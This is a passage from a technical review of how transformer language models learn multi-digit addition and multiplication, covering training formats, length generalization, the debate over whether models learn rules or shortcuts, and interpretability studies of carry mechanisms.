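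In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens add up to 9, so such a model has to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens add up to 28 and the units can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the tens column could carry 2 or 3. With two random numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain in 10% of sums. This rises to 30% with four numbers and 90% with ten.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers. They predicted the accuracy of the first digit by assuming that a model guesses between two carries whenever the next column is not enough. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma and Mistral followed the predicted decline fairly closely. Their accuracy on whole answers fell much faster, as Gemma's scores show:

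| Numbers in the sum | Predicted accuracy, first digit | Gemma, whole answer | Gemma, units digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 54.5% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 24.5% | 54.4% |

The units digit doesn't depend on a carry, yet Gemma got it wrong in almost half of the five-number sums. Limited lookahead can't explain those errors, so adding several digits in one column seems to be hard in itself.

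A more direct test used groups of 100 two-number sums. Gemma and Mistral wrote the first digit correctly at least 99% of the time when the tens digits did not add up to 9, but only 71% to 86% of the time when they did. This supports the prediction about where the models fail. However, guessing would give about 50%, so the models must get some information from the units column.

Llama 3 writes three digits per token, so it was tested on six-digit sums. It predicted the thousands digit well when a carry started in the hundreds, but much less accurately when the carry started in the tens. Larger tokens apparently did not extend the model's lookahead.

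### Padding and reversing products

A model can avoid arithmetic on positions if every digit always appears in the same place. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, tested this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it from scratch on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits, and it had to write each answer without any working:

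| Form | 73866 × 1001 in this form | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73866\*1001#73939866 | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Padded with zeros | 73866\*01001#0073939866 | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Product reversed | 73866\*1001#66893937 | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Padded and reversed | 73866\*01001#6689393700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With padding, the model can learn once which positions contribute to each digit of the answer. Reversal lets it start with the easiest digit. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, a model with both changes was at least 99% accurate on all sizes up to 12 × 12 digits and 84% accurate on 15 × 15.

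This success depended on the range of lengths used in training. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got only 2% of 5 × 5 products right, although models trained on shorter ranges had solved them all. Shen and colleagues had not tuned the training and suggest that more data might help. They did not test these models on products longer than those in training.

Short factors in the training data were essential. In an experiment with numbers of up to 10 digits, making one-digit factors a fifth as likely as other lengths reduced accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers from 100% to 1%. Without any one-digit factors, the model scored zero even on products of two four-digit numbers. A one-digit factor leaves a single product of digits in each column, which makes the basic steps easier to learn.

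Showing how such a step fits into a longer problem helped even more. The researchers changed a third of the examples in a set of products that were reversed but not padded. Replacing the second factor with its last digit gave 17% accuracy on 5 × 5 products. Keeping the whole second factor, but using a special sign to ask for the first factor times only that last digit, gave 98%.

### Addition without fixed positions

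Fixed positions become a problem when numbers grow longer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on 120,000 sums of up to 10 digits, with written working for each column. On 11-digit sums, the model left out digits and stopped after ten steps. They tried two changes to the working:

| Form of the working | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column by column | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
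| With random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| With the remaining digits repeated | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

Random spaces shift the digits, so the model can't rely on fixed positions. Before each step, the last form repeats the digits still to be added, and after the step it repeats the answer so far, much as Turing Programs later did. This form helped only when the model was pretrained.

The researchers also replaced the position vectors with random tags, filling part of each token's vector with random numbers that they redrew for each pass through the data and for testing. These tags let a model distinguish two 5s without tying either to a particular position. A model trained from scratch with the tags and the simple column-by-column working handled longer sums about as well as the model that repeated the remaining digits. The researchers did not test the tags on multiplication.

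Reliance on position also made it hard to use addition in conversation. Shen and colleagues trained models on dialogues in which a student asks a teacher for a sum. About 12,200 dialogues had two- or three-digit numbers, but only about 1,040 had longer ones. Some models also trained on 120,000 bare sums, which included many more long numbers. The table shows their accuracy on five-digit sums inside a dialogue:

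| Position information | Dialogues only | With plain sums | With randomly spaced sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 13% | 12% | 82% |
| None | 11% | 99% | 99% |
| Random tags | 7% | 86% | 91% |

After training on dialogues and plain sums, the model with position vectors solved 98% of five-digit sums that stood alone but 12% of those in a dialogue. The model without position information solved 1% of the sums that stood alone and 99% of those in a dialogue. Random tags worked in both settings. Each score comes from 100 problems, but these differences are far too large to be chance.

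### Learning to work without writing it down

Writing out the intermediate steps makes multiplication easier but takes many tokens, about seventy for a five-digit multiplication according to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes an alternative in which a model is trained with the steps and they are gradually removed.

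Bai and colleagues trained a network with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers, written units digit first. The training examples initially included intermediate working. After each pass through the data, they removed eight tokens of this working, until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy after 13 passes. An identical network trained without working got about 81% of digits right but about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network trained without working did no better.

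In the first layer of the successful network, each head attends to one digit from each operand, so the product of that pair is available at a particular position in the text. The second layer attends to the positions with the pairs needed for the next answer digit. The researchers could recover the column total t_k much more accurately from this network's activations than from the ordinary network's.

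They then changed single operand digits to see which answer digits changed. In the successful network, a change affected the higher digits of the answer, as it should. The ordinary network lacked the right connections between the operands' low digits and the middle digits of the answer. It quickly learned the answer's two lowest digits and its highest digit, and then the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest.

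To fix this, Bai and colleagues added a small output to the second layer and trained it to predict t_k at each answer digit. For 47 × 36, the targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without writing out its working. The text of the problems was the same as before, so neither the written form nor the size of the network had made the task impossible. Training on the answers alone had not led the network to the right intermediate steps.

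Yet Shen and colleagues reached 100% on products of this size by training on answers alone. They trained their model on about 90 million examples, counting repeats, compared with at most about 5 million for the ordinary two-layer network. Their data also included short factors, which were essential in their own tests, whereas Bai and colleagues trained on 4 × 4 products. Training on answers alone can therefore work, but it seems to need many more examples, including some easier problems.

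Spaces between digits can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small models to write 4 × 4 products with the leading digit first and without intermediate steps. With a separate space token between digits, three runs scored 89%, 80% and 78%. A single run without spaces scored 1%. They suggest that each space gives the model a free position in which to prepare the next digit, but they have not ruled out that the extra tokens help simply by allowing more computation. Underscores brought no such benefit in the 2021 addition experiment, where the model had much less to compute for each digit.

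### One running total at a time

Writing out the working helps only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained small models to split products into parts, so that 84 × 32 becomes 2400 + 160 + 120 + 8. The models calculated the parts correctly but then had to add up to nine of them in one step. Even models that added two numbers perfectly got no more than 8% of products right.

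*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, by researchers at KAIST and Google, avoids this by having the model write running totals, so it never adds more than two numbers at once. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the input is "057+048+096=" and the output is "000>750>501>102", which lists the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed.

Each token also has two position numbers. One marks the digit's place value, as in basic position coupling. The other links each operand to the running total that the model must add it to, so 096 shares that position number with 501. To write the first digit of 102, the model needs only the 6 and the 5, which share both position numbers.

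The researchers trained models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and tested them on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. A model with two layers and two heads per layer was at least 90% accurate at every size, including the largest sums, which required 1,023 correct tokens in a row. All the models trained without running totals failed beyond the training range, even with coupled positions. Models that had running totals but not coupled positions failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

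Multiplication needs two stages of working and a third position number. For 37 × 925 = 34225, the model writes "581+470+333=58100>52900>52243". The first stage multiplies 37 by 5, 2 and 9, and the second adds the results one at a time:

| Position number | What it matches |
|---|---|
| First | Each digit of 37 with the same place in 185, 074 and 333 |
| Second | Each digit of 925 with its product in the first stage and the running total that includes it |
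| Third | Places in the final sum, shifted by one for each new product |

The third number is needed because 37 × 2 stands for 37 × 20. The product's last digit is a unit in the first stage but a ten in the second. The position numbers therefore shift the product, as a pupil does by writing each row one place further left.

After training on factors of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with at least 78.55% accuracy. With the same working but no coupled positions, they could only multiply numbers of up to about 12 digits each. Without working, they failed even on the lengths they were trained on. Earlier models by McLeish and colleagues, which used Abacus embeddings and no working, were almost perfectly accurate on trained lengths but also scored close to zero on longer products.

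### Finding digits and combining them

Coupled positions can help with multiplication even without written steps when one of the numbers is short. In earlier work by Cho and colleagues, a model trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers could do the same with 100-digit numbers. Each column in such a multiplication has at most two digit products, however long the other number is. When both numbers grow, each answer digit takes more work, and the same method fails without written steps.

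The main obstacle at lengths not seen in training therefore depends on the task. For adding two numbers or multiplying by a short number, the obstacle is mostly representation, because the model has little left to do once it can find the right digits. For sums of many numbers and products of two long ones, the model also needs more steps as the problem grows. Within a fixed range of lengths, enough training can fit those steps into the network's layers, as shown by the 12-digit products computed without writing out intermediate steps.

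Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changes both the layout and the number of steps. Wei places two binary numbers on a grid where each cell contains the product of one bit from each number. A small network then repeatedly applies the same rule, which updates each cell according to its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, a network with 321 parameters correctly multiplied every pair of 4,096-bit numbers in the test, using about one step per bit.

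Transformers given the same grid learned to perform a single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Although the layout already contained every digit product, they also needed a rule that stayed accurate over thousands of steps and did not depend on the size of the grid.

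## Tests that separate a learned rule from a shortcut

Wei's transformer gets single steps right but not long runs of them. Whether such a model has learned to multiply depends on what counts as learning a rule. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) define a rule as an algorithm that works consistently on all valid inputs. A shortcut gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the general rule. One example is checking only the three nearest columns for a carry.

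Saying that a model has learned the algorithm for addition can mean that it answers every possible sum correctly, which no finite set of test sums can establish. It can also mean that the model answers correctly on sums unlike its training data. Researchers can test this, but sums can differ from the training data in many ways, and a model may handle longer numbers yet fail on new symbols. Or it can mean that the model computes its answers by the same steps as the algorithm. This needs separate evidence from correct answers, because a model that follows the school method with occasional mistakes gets many long sums wrong, while a model that uses a quite different method could get them all right.

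High accuracy at the trained lengths does not show whether a model has learned a rule or a shortcut. The T5 model trained mostly on 60-digit numbers, for example, added them perfectly but failed on nearly all shorter ones. Keeping test sums out of the training set does not solve the problem. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) randomly split the 10,000 possible two-digit sums into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The training set contained all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a program that looks up each column in a table of those combinations solves every test sum. When Shintani instead kept certain pairs of units digits out of training, the same program scored zero.

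### What each test can show

| Test | Possible reasons for failure | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | The method is tied to certain lengths, or training never reached some position vectors | Random long sums rarely need long carry chains |
| Rare carry patterns | The model checks only nearby columns | Other patterns may still fail |
| Swapped operands | The method depends on the order, or the model makes random slips | A shortcut can treat both orders alike |
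| New symbols | The method is tied to the usual digits, or the model struggles to read the notation | The model may translate the symbols back into digits |
| Unusual layouts | The method is tied to places in the text | Training may have included similar layouts |

Carry tests are the most specific of these because a researcher can predict which sums a suspected shortcut will get wrong. Baeumel and colleagues used sums whose next column adds up to 9. Zhao and colleagues tried a broader set on small models that were more than 97% accurate on ordinary sums of three-digit numbers. They used sums with the largest possible carry in every column, such as 999 + 999, sums of closely related numbers, and sums close to a digit boundary. The models remained generally accurate, so they were not relying only on the rarity of hard carries, but their accuracy fell as the number of operands grew.

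### Matching pieces of a computation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave the main early statement of the shortcut view in *Faith and Fate*. They studied multiplication, a logic puzzle and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT got 55%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to rule out lack of practice as the cause of errors. Each factor had up to four digits, and the product of the two digit counts was at most 9, so the training included 3 × 3 digits but not 4 × 4. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes and failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out its working. They then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, because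 some networks start to generalize only at that point. They went through the problems without written working 60 times, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues treat a calculation as a graph that links each result to the results it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and the carry 6; 7 × 4 = 28; 28 + 6 = 34; and the answer, 343. They propose that a transformer matches whole pieces of such graphs to pieces it saw in training instead of applying the rule at each step. This would work on small problems, whose pieces recur often, but fail on large ones.

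As evidence, they counted how often the pieces of each test calculation appeared in the training data. Pieces from correctly solved problems appeared much more often than pieces from wrongly solved ones. Part of this difference comes from how they measured it, though. They took the pieces from the model's written working, and a piece containing a mistake cannot match correct training examples. Any way of solving the problems that sometimes produces mistakes would therefore show some difference of this kind.

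They also measured how much each part of the question reveals about each part of the answer:

$$\text{relative information gain} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about an answer digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the question digits X are known. The value is 1 for the last digit of a product given the last digits of both factors, because those digits determine it. The leading digits of the factors also reveal much about the leading digit of the product. Models learned these relationships, which explains how they could get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong.

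The model's written steps give more direct evidence of a shortcut. Dziri and colleagues tested products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, which they describe as unseen in training. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% followed steps with at least one mistake, so those answers cannot have come from the written steps alone.

They also found that mistakes inherited from an earlier step were usually more common than new ones, which is easier to reconcile with a learned rule. An inherited mistake is a correct step applied to a wrong number, the kind a pupil who knows the method makes after one slip. Their proof that small errors accumulate as a calculation gets longer is also compatible with a learned rule, because it holds for anyone who applies a rule imperfectly.

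### The dispute over MathGLM

A few months later, in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) presented MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter transformer trained from scratch on 50 million arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions. They reported "almost 100% accuracy" in the abstract. On their main test set, MathGLM scored 93.03% and GPT-4 scored 18.84%. The test problems often combine several operations, and the scoring rounds answers to two decimal places.

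Results on longer numbers were weaker. Training had started with numbers of up to five digits, and the researchers later added 50,000 problems with 5 to 12 digits:

| Digits | MathGLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 67.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 41.1% | 6.9% |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, argued that these figures refute the paper's title. A pocket calculator would score 100% in every row because it runs an algorithm for multiplication. In Marcus's reading, MathGLM never learns the algorithm. It generalizes "by similarity", so it does well on problems close to its training set and worse where training examples are sparse.

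The table covers a mix of operations, although Marcus treats it as a test of multiplication. On a separate test of multiplication alone, MathGLM scored 98.3% at three digits and 89.9% at five. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 products of single digits, and multiplying two 12-digit numbers takes 144. If a model used a correct method with a fixed chance of error on each product, and scored 85.2% at five digits, it would score about 40% at 12. This is only an illustration, since the table mixes operations, but it shows that a fall from 85% to 41% is not enough by itself to tell whether a model relies on similarity to training examples or applies a rule with occasional errors.

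A better argument for Marcus's reading is how close the wrong answers were. When MathGLM was trained to answer without writing out intermediate steps, it got 40.76% of the problems right but came within 1% of the correct value on 94.26%. It had apparently learned to estimate the size of an answer without computing all its digits. When it was trained to write out the steps, it got 93.03% right and came within 1% on 99.71%.

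### Swapped operands and new symbols

Yan and colleagues designed tests that depend less on a model's overall accuracy. They generated 100,000 additions with operands of up to 20 digits, and argued that a model should pass three tests if it has learned the rule. Its accuracy should never rise as the numbers grow longer, it should do equally well on A + B and B + A, and it should stay accurate when new symbols replace the digits.

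In the length test, accuracy reportedly drops at four to six digits and recovers at eight to ten. This pattern is faint in Qwen2.5 7B, the only model with a full table of results. Its accuracy falls from 99% at one digit to 79% at nine, stays there up to 13 digits, and rises only between 19 and 20 digits, from 51.5% to 57.7%. The tokenizer can also cause an uneven curve. Bie and colleagues found that misalignment errors often recur at regular intervals of length, which would happen if a model used one method on numbers split into groups of three digits.

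For the order test, the researchers counted how often a model was right on A + B but wrong on B + A. For three small models, the average was about 20% of 50,000 pairs. But a model that makes mistakes at random also fails this test. If its accuracy is p and its results on the two orders are unrelated, it will be right on A + B and wrong on B + A with probability p(1 − p):

| Model | Accuracy on addition | Right on A + B, wrong on B + A | p(1 − p) |
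|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 23.8% | 22.1% |

The counts are close to what we would expect if the results for the two orders were unrelated, so they add little to the fact that these models often make mistakes. In a stricter and more informative version of the test, Yan and colleagues had larger models answer each sum ten times with some randomness and counted only the pairs where the difference between the two orders held in all ten attempts. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs, or 3.5%, and Qwen2.5 72B had 25. Random slips would rarely repeat ten times, so the order of the operands does seem to affect Llama's answers on some sums.

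In the symbol test, the prompt defines ten letters by listing their sums, such as "e + e = da", without giving the digit each letter stands for. It then gives instructions for aligning the numbers, adding the columns and carrying, followed by two solved examples. One is "dcce + dae = adaa", which stands for 1996 + 126 = 2122.

| Model | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
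| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns tied to ordinary digits. Their abstract reports accuracy of 7.5% or lower on symbols, but several models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes out long reasoning before answering, solved more than half of the sums. Exact-match scoring may also exaggerate the drop in accuracy, since a model with 80% of digits right would get about 9% of 11-digit answers entirely right if its errors were independent.

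Fine-tuning on one notation did not carry over to the other. After training on sums in digits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97.2% on digits and 0% on symbols. After training on symbols, it scored 30.7% on symbols and 0% on digits. If the model had kept a single procedure for addition and only learned to read a new notation, it should still have solved some sums in digits.

### One score, several faults

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how a model fails. Shintani studied this with very small transformers trained on all 10,000 two-digit additions, written with fixed widths, as in "49+07=056". These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry that a column can have in addition of any length, so a missing combination could not explain a model's failure on three-digit numbers.

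The models failed for different reasons, which became visible one after another as Shintani added training examples to correct each fault:

| Fault | Examples added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read 49 + 7 when it is written "049+007" | The same sums in the three-digit layout | Accuracy on these sums rises from 0.1% to 44% |
| Treats the hundreds digit as a signal that a carry has arrived | Sums aimed at the hundreds digit | The top two digits are right in 31–69% of answers, up from 0–4% |
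| Attaches wrong lower digits to correct upper ones | Lower digits taught together with the correct upper ones | 54–70% of answers are right, compared with 31–42% in a control |
| Writes a tens digit that is too low or too high, depending on the carry | Sums aimed at that error | Accuracy on the hardest sums rises from 66% to 82% |

The model that failed on the new layout had been 92% accurate in the old one, on sums of the same numbers. Shintani also tried simplified versions of coupled positions and digit embeddings, but none solved the layout problem without examples in the new layout. Those methods had worked in earlier studies, but on larger models trained on many lengths.

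The mistake in the hundreds digit is a clear example of a shortcut. Two two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit in training is 1 when the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. Using only the carry to determine that digit works on all 10,000 training sums but fails on 241 + 320 = 561, where the digit should be 5. More training on two-digit sums would not have corrected the mistake, and adding the same quantity of familiar examples had almost no effect.

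Correcting the hundreds digit barely improved exact match, which stayed below 5% because the lower digits were still wrong. Judged by that score alone, the repair would have seemed to fail. Each repair used examples of the kind of sum that the model had got wrong, so the final scores do not show that it could have learned the rule from two-digit sums. The models were also tiny, with one or two layers, and larger ones may fail in a different order.

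### Replies to the shortcut view

A symbol test may measure how well a model reads unfamiliar notation. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, also replaced digits with symbols, but they gave the models a key from each symbol to its digit, put spaces between the symbols and used numbers of three to five digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o scored 94% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100%, compared with 9.6% and 16.1% in the test by Yan and colleagues.

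The two tests differ in several ways. With a key, a model can translate the symbols into digits and add as usual, so success does not show that it can add in the new symbols. The shorter numbers also make exact match easier. Yan and colleagues wrote their letters without spaces, so a tokenizer could split "dcce" into pieces of uneven length, as T5's tokenizer did with plain decimals in 2021. Their symbol test therefore changed how the digits aligned as well as how they looked.

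The usual meaning of a symbol evidently interferes with a new one, so unfamiliar notation is not the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 7B a code in which digits stood for other digits, such as 0 for 1. The tokens were familiar, but accuracy on numbers of one to three digits was 1.3%, compared with 55% for letters. De Leeuw and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell when the symbols formed a real question. In one case, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. On one-word questions of this kind, GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got only 40% right, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 94%. People might find such codes confusing too, but neither study tested people.

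People also make mistakes on long sums, and nobody concludes that they don't know how to add. Yan and colleagues accept this, which is why their length test allows accuracy to fall but not to recover. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a numerical version of the argument, in direct reply to Dziri and colleagues. They suppose that a model follows a correct procedure but that its attention is slightly off, so small errors build up over the length of a task until one crosses a threshold and produces a wrong token. This gives an accuracy of

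$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways a token can go wrong, and the ratio of the two gamma functions is the probability that the error stays below the threshold. With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.001, accuracy falls from over 99.9% at length 10 to 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100, so a small, constant noise rate can cause a steep collapse.

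The formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on most of eight tasks, including multiplying 7869 by numbers of increasing length. The formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so a good fit to a smoothly falling curve is not strong evidence alone. The exception, plain addition, is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was too erratic to fit, but the formula worked when the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model normally uses different methods at different lengths, which is close to what Yan and colleagues suspected.

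Labeling each digit with its place also helped. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that the digit in place k came with the tag x^k, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. If a change of notation can restore so much accuracy, the original failure does not show that the model lacked the rule.

Another reply to the shortcut view is that some models succeed on numbers much longer than those in their training data. Models with index hints trained on up to 40 digits have handled 100, and models with coupled positions trained on up to 30 have handled 200. The leading digits of a 200-digit sum can depend on far more columns than any training sum had, so the model cannot have matched the whole calculation to one it had seen. It could have matched single columns, but looking up one column at a time and passing on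 the carry is the method taught in school. The shortcut view therefore differs from the claim that the model learned the rule only if the matched pieces are larger than single steps. This evidence is limited because in both cases a program had already marked which digits belong together.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested the matching view on a simpler rule. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and the row changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells, itself and its two neighbors, are 1. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never showed the model the correct result for one of them. Changing any one cell in a pattern reverses the result, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that several standard methods that predict from similarity must fail here.

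A two-layer transformer could work out the missing result, because a wrong guess caused errors in later steps that did count in training. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded in the shorter training, but 47 of 60 did when Gray trained longer on the patterns that had failed at first. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only match similar cases. Gray accepts that they often do only this in practice and that they fail on longer inputs, and leaves open how often large language models do more.

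### What would count as decisive

The two sides set different standards for deciding whether a model has learned the rule. Marcus asks for the reliability of a calculator, which scores 100% at every size it can display. Dziri and colleagues also describe full mastery as perfect scores both inside and outside the training range. By this standard, a model with even one systematic failure has not learned the rule, and no experiment so far has shown a model meeting the standard for numbers of unlimited length. Yan and colleagues would accept consistent behaviour across lengths, orders and symbols, even with some errors.

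Gray treats a single success as decisive if matching provably could not have produced it, because Gray's question is what transformers can learn. Raju and Netrapalli look at the pattern of errors instead. They count a model as following a procedure if one constant noise rate explains its accuracy at every length. A model could meet both criteria and still fail Marcus's test.

Claims that a model follows particular steps need evidence from inside the network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* sets a demanding standard for addition. Researchers would have to find an internal representation they can alter to change one answer digit and the resulting carry without disturbing the rest of the calculation. According to its review of earlier work, nobody had found such a representation, and no study had established a conventional algorithm inside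 a large reasoning model.

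## What networks that add compute inside

To find out which steps a network follows, researchers read its activations or change them. To read them, researchers usually train a probe to predict some quantity from the activations. If a probe can tell from the activations at the equals sign of "368 + 457 =" that the units column carries, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Changing an activation tests whether the model uses the information. In patching, for example, a researcher could run the model on 361 + 457, where the units don't carry, and copy one activation from that run into the run on 368 + 457. If the answer changes from 825 to 815, that activation gave the tens column its carry and affected nothing else. In ablation, researchers remove an activation or replace it with an average.

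### Digits and carries in small networks

The clearest findings come from small networks trained only on arithmetic, with one token per digit. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer network with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers and writes the leading digit first. The network starts calculating only at the equals sign, and its heads then move through the columns from left to right, one per step.

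For the thousands digit of the answer, one head attends to the operands' thousands digits, another to their hundreds digits and the third to their tens digits. Quirke and Barez ablated each head separately on sums without carries. Ablating the head on the thousands raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to about 0.08. They conclude that the first head supplies the column sum. The head on the hundreds shows whether that column carries, sums to exactly 9 or does neither, and the head on the tens shows whether that column carries. Together, the three heads can give 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. They suggest that the feed-forward layer, the small network at each position, has memorized the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this.

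Such a network can't follow a long carry chain, because it uses at most two columns to the right of the digit it is computing. It was about 99% accurate, but it gave 555 + 446 as 0901 instead of 1001. Random training sums allow this kind of shortcut, which is visible here in the network's parts as well as in its mistakes.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) removed the weakness with a second layer and different training data in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They adjusted 60% of the training problems to include rare cases more often, mainly long chains. Adding more long chains had not been enough for a one-layer network. They trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

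The accurate networks add by a method that suits writing from left to right. They first classify each column by whether it carries on its own, then settle the uncertain columns using those to the right. For 555 + 448 = 1003, this gives:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two digits | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Carry, judged from this column alone | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| Carry, after using the columns to the right | Yes | Yes | Yes |

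An automated search found the parts this method needs in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although which head did which job varied between networks. In the four networks examined most closely, patching in a different carry changed exactly the answer digit that depended on it, while patching in an activation with the same carry did not. In another test, keeping 48 of the 152 components of a five-digit network and replacing the rest with averages preserved 94% of its accuracy, while keeping 48 randomly chosen components preserved none.

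This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a correct carrying procedure. But each network handles numbers of one fixed length, so the procedure could still depend on the digits' positions in the text. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about larger models.

Changing the written form of numbers has also made a carry easier to find inside a network. Satariyan and colleagues examined the small network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers once spaces separated the digits. The network predicts each answer digit from the space before it. The activations at that space lie roughly on a ring, and the position on the ring gives the incoming carry, which ranged from 0 to 30.

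They then paired problems that had the same column sum but different carries, and copied activations from one problem to the other. When they copied the activation at the space before the thousands digit, after the fifth of six layers, the network wrote the digit implied by the other carry in 84% of cases. For the ten-thousands digit, this happened in only 15% of cases, because much of the carry information was still at a neighbouring space. The activation may hold the column total with the carry already added rather than the carry alone, since these pairs can't distinguish the two. Still, the result fits the suggestion that a space gives the network somewhere to prepare the next digit.

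### Separate digits inside a single token

Pretrained models often read a number such as 832 as one token, so the input doesn't separate its digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that the digits can be recovered anyway. They suspected this because Llama 3 8B tends to get individual digits wrong. When adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831, although 831 is closer.

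Their probes place each digit at one of ten points on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers of up to four digits and tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B, which has a token for each number up to 999, and 92% in Mistral 7B, which reads one digit at a time. Probes for most other bases got fewer than 20% right, and a probe trained to identify the whole number from a single circle got fewer than 1%. The two models therefore encode numbers in similar ways despite their different tokenizers.

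Interventions gave weaker results. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10–15% of cases, although about half of its answers came close. Random replacement would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the model does use this code. It may also have other copies of the number, or may have passed on some of the information before the intervention. The test is also limited because adding zero requires no real addition.

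*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a similar division by digit in the calculation itself, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. Researchers can alter these groups largely independently. To test carries, they changed the units group in a way that should have produced a carry into the tens. The paper concludes that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

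### Rough size and exact remainder

A model can also find a sum without working digit by digit, by combining a rough range for the answer with its last digit. For example, an answer between 102 and 110 that ends in 8 must be 108. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* presents evidence that GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, does something like this. The model reached 99.7% accuracy after fine-tuning on sums of numbers up to 260, a limit chosen so that every operand and answer was a single token.

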